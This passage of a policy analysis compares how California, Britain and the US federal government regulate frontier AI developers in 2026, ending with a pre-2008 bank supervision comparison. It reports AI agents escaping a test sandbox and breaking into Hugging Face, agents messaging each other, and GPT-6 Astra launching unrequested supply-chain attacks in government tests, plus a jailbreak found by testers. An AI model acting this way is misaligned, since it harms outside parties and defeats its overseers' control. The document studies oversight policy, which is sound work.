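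Lawmakers who lower the maximum fine may also make a fine less likely, which reduces the expected penalty further. Suing a frontier developer ties up a team of lawyers for years, and an Attorney General may not want to commit them to a case worth $1 million.

The arithmetic leaves out a good deal, most of which would make enforcement look stronger. SB 53's limit applies to each violation, and the section on penalties does not specify whether a company that ignores its framework for 30 days has committed one violation or thirty. Thirty violations would carry penalties of up to $30 million, or about six and a half hours of revenue.

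Bonta's lawsuit raises the same difficulty with much more money at stake. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than one maximum fine under SB 53. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, a single defendant could owe $2.5 billion.

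Court orders may matter more than any of these fines. An order that stopped a developer from running agents until it had secured its test environment could delay a new model by months, and falling that far behind competitors is very expensive. Reputation matters too, since banks and hospitals may hesitate to give their data to a company whose agents have robbed a business partner. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer without being fined, so it clearly responds to pressures other than fines. But these pressures are strong mainly when the public hears about a failure. A developer that expects its lapse to stay secret can ignore most of them, which leaves little besides the small fine to deter it.

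### Disclosure first, auditors second

SB 53 has a reasonable defence. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, calls transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy". He argues that lawmakers do not yet know which harms AI will cause, so they should first require companies to disclose information, then use it to write better-targeted rules. A detailed testing standard written in 2024 might well have missed agents that leave messages for one another. Newsom's office similarly says the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Disclosure rules also cost companies little and are easier to pass over their opposition.

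This defence is only as good as the evidence the law produces. SB 53 gave the Midas Project a published promise to hold OpenAI to. But it produced no evidence about the largest incident so far, and the public learned the details because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to reveal them. OpenAI also set limits on the investigators it invited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

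Independent auditors are the obvious way to get the information a company leaves out. In September 2026 OpenAI backed four California bills, including one to create a framework for independent safety assessments and another to set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, from the newsletter AI Central, reports that Newsom signed two bills that together created the first state framework for independent AI auditing. He also ordered research into a kill switch for rogue agents, two years after vetoing a bill that would have required one.

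Illinois has gone further with SB 315, passed in 2026, which is the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The requirement applies even to companies that would rather not be audited, whereas setting standards for auditors helps those that want a credible audit.

AI Central's commentary is sceptical of the whole approach. It argues that audits and similar remedies concern a company's procedures, whereas the attack resulted from a poorly engineered sandbox. It also argues that small developers will find the paperwork much harder to afford than large ones. The argument about engineering seems too strong, since a competent auditor could test a sandbox or read old security alerts. Whether auditors do so will depend on what the law lets them see and on who chooses and pays them. Researchers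 have studied how auditors are chosen and paid at Indian factories.

The auditors' findings must also reach someone who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing information about models that companies use internally, even though the federal government would have to handle any serious threat to national security. Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. An auditor there could discover that agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company, yet the developer might have no duty to report the escape to the state.

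## Britain: technical expertise without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since 2023, often before their release, and employs people who used to work for the companies that build them. But Britain has no law on frontier models for the institute or anyone else to enforce. California has nearly the opposite problem, since it can sue a frontier developer but has few ways to find out what happens inside one. Britain's lack of a law despite its expertise suggests that ignorance is not the main obstacle to regulation.

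### The institute and its tests

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By 2026 it listed more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. For comparison, the EU's AI Office had 38 people working on AI safety in July.

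The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the Prime Minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A company would find it hard to evade their questions by citing technical detail.

In February 2026 the government told the House of Lords that the institute had run more than 30 tests of frontier models in a couple of months. The record, republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), describes them as tests against "clear red lines", including deception and self-replication (a model copying itself without permission). The government did not say what would happen if a model crossed one.

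In one published test, the institute ran an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in a simulated network with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. Testers were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra carried out such an attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

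The AI Security Institute has had trouble with its own tests too, and has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine hacking evaluation. On 1 October 2026 it described recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. A regulator would need to consider carefully what standard of containment to demand from companies if a government laboratory with no product to launch finds it difficult to contain agents.

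### What the institute cannot require

The institute calls itself a research organisation. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the limits of that role in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

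OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, according to AFP, and the institute published its finding on 28 September. The institute may well have told OpenAI about the problem earlier, and the public version has the filters that the testers had switched off, so the release may have been reasonable. But the institute could not have ordered OpenAI to wait.

No other British body has a general power to do so. In February Baroness Chakrabarti asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which regulators could block an AI system because of risks in its design. He mentioned conditions on automated decisions in a 2025 data law, and said that in most other areas regulators check compliance afterwards (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2026).

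The institute also lacks information that more engineers would not provide. Testing a model shows what it can do, but not how the company runs it or how quickly staff respond to an alert. The attack on Hugging Face happened inside OpenAI's own testing programme, and the institute had no legal right to a report of it. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements existed for such incidents, whether he thought they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

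### Changes that followed a test

Developers have changed their safeguards after government testing. In September 2025 Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic said it then restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. The same month, OpenAI said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes.

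The institute had a real effect in these cases without a law or a fine. Computer Weekly quoted Narayan in December 2025 describing its work as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before they are widely used", which is a fair description of these cases. But the evidence comes from the companies, which also chose what to publish. In both cases, the institute was helping a company with something it already wanted to do. A developer that has spent heavily on filters against bioweapons is usually glad to learn how somebody got through them. Neither account describes a company that gave up a profitable release because the institute objected.

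### When access or information came late

The institute's access to models has been less reliable than the good cases suggest. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. Politico reported the following spring that the institute had been unable to get some of these models. Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee raised this as a concern in 2024 and asked the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack powers.

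At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they manage severe risks. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without the safety report that usually accompanies a launch. It published a short report about three weeks later, but critics said this gave too little detail to judge Google's tests. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the institute, had checked its models.

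The dispute was about what Google told the public, so the institute may have known a good deal more than the letter's signatories. But the government could do little even if it agreed with the signatories. Asked a month before the letter what the government was doing about companies that might not honour the Seoul commitments, the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that it expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was discussing the matter with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

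At a hearing in July 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, said the United States had held up British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. In his reply, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan did not dispute this and spoke about securing chips and building up British suppliers. Neither man said whether the delay had affected the institute. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, Narayan said at the same hearing that the institute already had early access to recent leading models, including Google DeepMind's. In October the government said tests of the latest generation were under way after work with developers "and the US Government".

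### Would compulsion produce worse information?

The best argument for the British arrangement is that companies tell a cooperative institute things they would never volunteer to a regulator. Ministers have mostly implied this argument. Even when the government was promising a law, it wanted to give the institute a legal basis in order to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role", according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

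Engineers who expect a tester to help them will share far more than lawyers who expect a lawsuit. For tests it described in 2025, OpenAI gave government testers unpublished details of its safeguards and let them work with some protections turned off. A year later, according to California's Attorney General, the company gave him very little in response to a subpoena. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a subpoena about an attack is much more hostile than an offer to find bugs.

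The argument works best for information that the company wants the government to have and is weaker for information that might embarrass the company or delay a launch, which is the kind involved in the late cases. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the European Commission documents voluntarily after the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In a related complaint in November, Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe.

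Legal powers would not have secured access in every case. A British law could not make an American company hand over a model that the US government had told it to hold back. The MPs on Byrne's committee acknowledge that most of the leading developers are headquartered outside British jurisdiction. A power to demand access would have been more useful in 2024, when the companies themselves were reportedly the obstacle.

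Britain could give a regulator legal powers and still keep testers who are on friendly terms with companies. The committee proposes a separate regulator that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The institute would remain a source of technical evidence. Companies might become more guarded if they thought its findings went straight to the regulator, so the rules on sharing would matter a great deal. The two bodies should therefore be separated carefully, but this risk is a fairly weak argument against having a regulator.

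### From a promised law to no bill

Britain's reluctance to regulate AI began as an open policy. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper setting out a "pro-innovation" approach. It left AI to existing regulators and put off new legal duties because rigid requirements might hold back innovation. By autumn, the chair of a Lords committee observed that ministers were talking much more about safety. Viscount Camrose, the minister answering him, thought there might be "a false dichotomy" between safety and innovation, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

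Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The campaign group ControlAI recalls that Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said Labour would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory. The new government agreed with the science committee that AI needed its own legislation and said it would publish a consultation "shortly". The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill that officials were already drafting to address public safety risks while supporting growth.

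By February 2026 ministers were making a different case. In a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". That means supervising the bank or hospital that uses a model more than the company that trained it. Two days later he told the human rights committee that AI was much more like the internet than like a medicine, which needs approval before sale. He called it "an appropriate starting position" for the institute to check models before release and for regulators to enforce the rules afterwards.

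He also welcomed a change in governments' concerns. He said the Bletchley summit had been an insular conversation among about 250 people about very long-term risks, whereas a recent summit in India had concentrated on harms that people already experience, such as those to children. Someone who understands the technology well can hold this considered view of priorities, but it looked weaker less than five months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

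The summer's incidents only partly changed ministers' position. On 7 September 2026 the government published an *Artificial intelligence update* that listed no frontier AI bill. The next day it declined to support a proposed ban on superintelligent AI but left open narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

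In October Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions possible changes to a cybersecurity bill and work on how to identify and report near misses. The bill is mainly about protecting essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, and the government had not yet settled the details. Narayan's message to developers that could not control their models' risks was "do not release the system", but he had no power to make them follow it.

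### Choice or slow lawmaking

Some of the delay looks like ordinary slowness. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department responsible for AI. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes peers pressing ministers about what would happen to the department's strategy and funding. Britain had also not ratified an international convention on AI and human rights about 18 months after signing it. Narayan told the human rights committee that he saw no significant obstacle to ratification, only an extensive programme of work. If he is right, the delay in ratifying is a fairly clear case of inertia.

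The missing frontier bill is harder to explain by a lack of parliamentary time, because ministers legislated on AI when they wanted to. By February they had sought powers in a policing bill to close gaps in the law on chatbots, after concern about suicide and self-harm. They had also clarified developers' criminal liability for models that can produce child sexual abuse material. A government that is merely late with a bill would normally keep saying that the bill is needed, but this one began to argue that regulation belonged elsewhere.

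Industry influence may have contributed to that change, but the evidence is thin. In her September letter, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. The appointment shows how close the industry is to government, but it cannot have caused ministers to let the bill slide, because it came afterwards. Lord Rook also raised with Narayan rumours that Britain's wish for a technology deal with Washington was weakening its ties with other countries. Narayan replied that Britain was working with many governments.

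Burnham's arrival complicates the argument that ignorance isn't the problem. He told MPs on 30 November that he "had to be persuaded" to give the AI minister a seat in Cabinet, and that Narayan had since greatly improved everyone's understanding, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The day before, the institute's directors had warned him in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He read parts of the letter aloud, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. A government can employ a hundred experts while its leader knows little about their subject, and getting their advice to Burnham seems to have made a difference.

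Labour's ministers accepted the need for binding rules in 2024, but their commitment to a law weakened even as they learned more about the dangers over the next two years. Ignorance among the party's leaders therefore does not explain why Labour dropped its plan, and a preference for light regulation fits much better.

Burnham's response to the letter also relied on persuasion. He set out four principles, including that developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations. He hopes the G20 countries will agree on a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he acknowledged that the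 world could not wait until then to act.

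## The US federal government: policy reversed by changes of leadership

Britain's ministers took about two years to drop their plan for a law on frontier AI. President Trump revoked the main US federal duty on frontier developers on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. His administration has since opposed most new AI rules. Yet in June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off two of its best models for all customers worldwide.

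### The duty to report training runs

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, notes that the order mainly gave instructions to federal agencies. But a company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, had to tell the Commerce Department that it had done so, how it protected the training run and the model's weights, and what its testers had found when they tried to make the model do harm. The order based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry.

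Developers only had to supply information, so a company could report an alarming test result and still release the model. The security questions also focused more on theft and sabotage than on models breaking out, so the reports might not have revealed the weak sandboxes behind the incidents of 2026.

In September 2024, more than ten months after the order, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The rule was unfinished when Biden left office and never took effect. The delay probably made the policy easier to reverse, because a president can revoke an order with a signature, while officials generally need a new round of public comment to repeal a finished rule. But finishing it might not have helped much. In January 2025 the outgoing administration completed another rule, which extended export controls to model weights, and Trump's officials adopted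 a policy of not enforcing it, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### Voluntary testing under a new name

Biden's Commerce Department had also set up an AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was now to focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. The change lifted no obligations from developers, since the institute had never been able to compel them, and the testing continued. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that three more companies agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models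 with the centre.

Trump signed an order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls its logic "structurally identical" to that of Biden's policy, because both presidents wanted the government to see powerful models before the public does. The aims are alike, but developers had to provide information under Biden's order and can choose whether to do so under Trump's. If a developer agrees, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

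In August, officials and leading companies met at the White House to settle how these reviews would work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the meeting produced a voluntary framework, and that the government annoyed smaller developers by keeping it private. A company that ignores such a framework breaks no law, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

| Federal step | What it required of developers | What became of it |
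|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Report large training runs, security measures and test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Proposed Commerce rule, September 2024 | Make these reports every quarter | It never took effect |
| AI Safety Institute | Nothing; some developers chose to share models | It got a new name and remit in June 2025, and testing continued |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Nothing; it told officials to challenge the laws | It had produced no court ruling against a state law by late November 2026 |
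| Order on advanced AI, June 2026 | Nothing; developers may offer early access | It remains the basis for voluntary reviews |
| Export letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Get a licence before any foreign person uses its Mythos or Fable models | Commerce eased it on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing enforceable; the signatories promised controls and audits | The first deadline is 31 December 2026 |

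### Federal action against state laws

The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress did not help. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump signed an order telling the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

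The pressure seems to have worked better on state politicians than in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, that federal law overrides conflicting state laws like Colorado's original one. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to do that.

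Utah is the clearest case. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California requires. His bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill then failed in that chamber (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Inertia is a poor explanation for this, because the White House chose to intervene against a state bill. The administration also favors light regulation more than Republicans in general do, since Fiefia went on to unseat a sitting Republican senator with 69.5% of the primary vote.

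### The restrictions on Mythos

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's order disclaimed any power to license models, the Commerce Department in effect required a licence for two of them, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could no longer let any foreign person use either model without the department's permission, even an employee in the United States. The company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

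The process began when an Amazon researcher found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). How serious this was is still disputed. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said other companies' models could do the same things (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). According to one single-source report, officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

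The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Export law traditionally covers handing over goods, software or technical information. A customer who sends questions to Mythos over the internet receives only answers, while the model stays on a server. Commerce had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that this kind of remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to it, which suggests that many legislators thought the power did not exist. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the letter.

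On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the Mythos restriction. The department lifted the remaining limits on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The episode lasted 18 days.

It also affected a company that had received no letter. On 26 June another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. Trump's order did not oblige it to agree, but a request carries more weight when it comes from a government that has just forced a competitor's product off the market. Ayres and Braithwaite would recognise this effect, although in their pyramid companies know in advance what will bring a heavier sanction, which Anthropic could hardly have known.

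Federal officials restricted two leading models within days, which is evidence against inertia as a general explanation of federal policy. Their authority to do this was doubtful. The European Commission has much firmer powers to question developers, yet it took more than two months to send specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The episode also weakens the explanation that enforcement is weak because the law does not reach far enough, since a gap in the law did not stop these officials.

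Still, a letter is much easier to produce than a system of regulation. Commerce did not have to hear public comments, prove a breach or publish its reasons. Hoefer warns that a series of such decisions can become, in effect, a rule that nobody has debated. The department had taken more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule, so it may act quickly in an emergency but slowly on routine work.

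### A missing rule and an unenforced one

Most of this record concerns rules that the federal government decided not to have. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no federal rule set a standard for OpenAI's test environments, so federal inspectors had no such standard to enforce. The motives of the people who decided against such a rule help explain its absence, but they are weak evidence of how agencies enforce the rules they have.

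Nvidia makes the leading AI chips, and US export controls restrict their sale to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies on 23 November 2026, after weeks of bad publicity. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

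The same department, under the same secretary, restricted Anthropic in days but took about a year after passing on the Megaspeed case to restrict that company. Part of the difference is surely practical, since smuggling is hard to prove and the letter to Anthropic required no proof of wrongdoing. But general slowness can't explain both cases. The attention of senior officials probably mattered a great deal. Nvidia's standing with the administration may have mattered too, though the timing of a lawyer's call doesn't prove that the call changed anything.

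The FTC's inquiry is another attempt to enforce existing law. On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed that the commission was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The commission can act against deceptive business practices in almost any industry, so it doesn't need an AI law to pursue a developer that misleads the public about safety. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. A detailed order on testing could still matter more than a fine.

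### The administration's case for restraint

There are better arguments for Trump's policy than the ones he has made himself. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and said strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The argument from competition with China is most convincing on timing, because America's lead may last only months. If a 90-day review delayed every American model and Chinese developers faced no similar delay, it could use up much of that lead. American banks and utilities would also lose weeks of using the newest model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as good. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) explains that the administration's AI Action Plan of July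 2025 made global leadership its central aim.

The second argument for overriding state AI laws is their cost. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. A start-up can't easily follow dozens of laws that define AI differently. CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. More than 90% of the benefit therefore depends on CCIA's own guess about how much state laws slow adoption.

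The cost argument is also weaker for frontier developers than for other companies. Utah's failed bill, like California's SB 53, applied its heaviest duties only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws, but three laws for a few very rich companies are unlikely to create a patchwork that would ruin a start-up.

Doubts about verification are harder to answer. A foreign government can hide a training run, and even at home, counting the operations used in training may not identify the dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual thresholds. They add that developers often restart failed runs and use one model to generate data for the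 next, so a regulator would have to decide whether to count all that computation as training. They also note the government's "dearth of technical expertise".

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead that duties should apply to any company that spends above a certain amount on AI research or computing, which is much easier to check than the details of a training run. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, so the administration had an adviser who knew what was wrong with the old reporting duty and how to design a better one. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for why the administration did not adopt a replacement.

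The administration's actions somewhat undercut these arguments. During the Mythos restrictions, American companies that wanted to repair their systems lost access to a leading model for at least two weeks, the harm that opponents of a long review fear. In September, the administration also asked developers to hire outside auditors, which makes little sense if nobody can verify what developers do.

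### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws but has no legal force itself. The same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

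The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the controls should ensure that models do not enter other systems "in unexpected ways". This addresses the summer's failures more directly than the 2023 White House commitments did.

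A company that misses these dates will not break any law. Each company also writes its own standards and hires its own auditor, and the published terms do not require it to share the auditor's findings with outsiders. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their own association. The accord might gain some legal force indirectly, because a developer that publicly claims to follow it while ignoring it could be deceiving its customers. The FTC can pursue such deception, but only if it learns that the developer is ignoring the accord.

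Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The deadlines will show fairly soon whether the companies do what they agreed to, but a company can hire an auditor on time and still limit what the auditor may see.

### Lobbying and election money

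OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Election spending is far larger. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

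These sums show that AI companies care about who wins elections, but not what the companies got for their money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects a strict law to cost it $1 billion, and that $20 million in political spending would lower the chance of it passing by three percentage points. The spending would save the company $30 million on average, so it would be worthwhile even though it would make no difference 97 times out of 100. Much of the money may also go to politicians who already agreed with the donor, as the former congressional staffer told Wei's team.

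The industry's interests are also mixed. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns that large developers may support safety rules because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. It draws on an economist's account of American alcohol bans, which Baptists and bootleggers both supported for different reasons. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has a similar suspicion. He said "no, no, no" to proposals that would exempt AI companies from competition law and let them help write their own rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

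A specific change that followed a specific request would be better evidence of influence. The June order comes closest. A draft from May gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed version allows 30 (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). One consultant told PPC Land that Trump delayed signing the earlier draft after objections from the industry, including from Sacks. This is plausibly capture as Wei and colleagues use the term. However, Trump's stated reason was American leadership in AI, and he may have needed little persuading.

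### Bills in Congress

Slow procedure is more evident in Congress than in the administration. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to fast-track a bill requiring a kill switch in advanced AI models. Fast-tracking needed the consent of every senator, and Rand Paul objected. He said Congress should understand the technology better first and proposed a committee to study it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy answered that another study would mean more delay. Paul may sincerely want to learn more, but the need for more study is also a convenient reason to wait for a senator who dislikes regulation.

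Senate negotiators had been working on a stronger bill that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, split their 269-page draft into 11 bills because the full draft would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

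Their main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, would come closest to creating a federal safety regulator. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The original version would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, but Obernolte had not agreed to it.

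The midterm elections on 3 November improved the prospects for such a law. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can pass bills in the House and hold hearings in both chambers, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto from Trump would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all were present. Democrats would therefore need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

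Even then, enforcement would depend on the president's appointees. The FRONTIER Act gives its strongest power to the commerce secretary, who answers to Trump until January 2029. The secretary could use it as quickly as Lutnick restricted Mythos, or leave it unused, as the Commerce Department did with the rule on model weights.

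## Bank supervision before 2008: light touch as official policy

Outsiders can rarely see why a regulator leaves a power unused. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised the country's banks until 2013, is an exception. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) collapsed under its supervision in October 2008, and the government put £45.5 billion into the bank to keep it operating. Three years later the FSA published a long account of what its staff had known and why they had done so little about it. British ministers of the time had also publicly asked for light regulation, so there is direct evidence of the policy.

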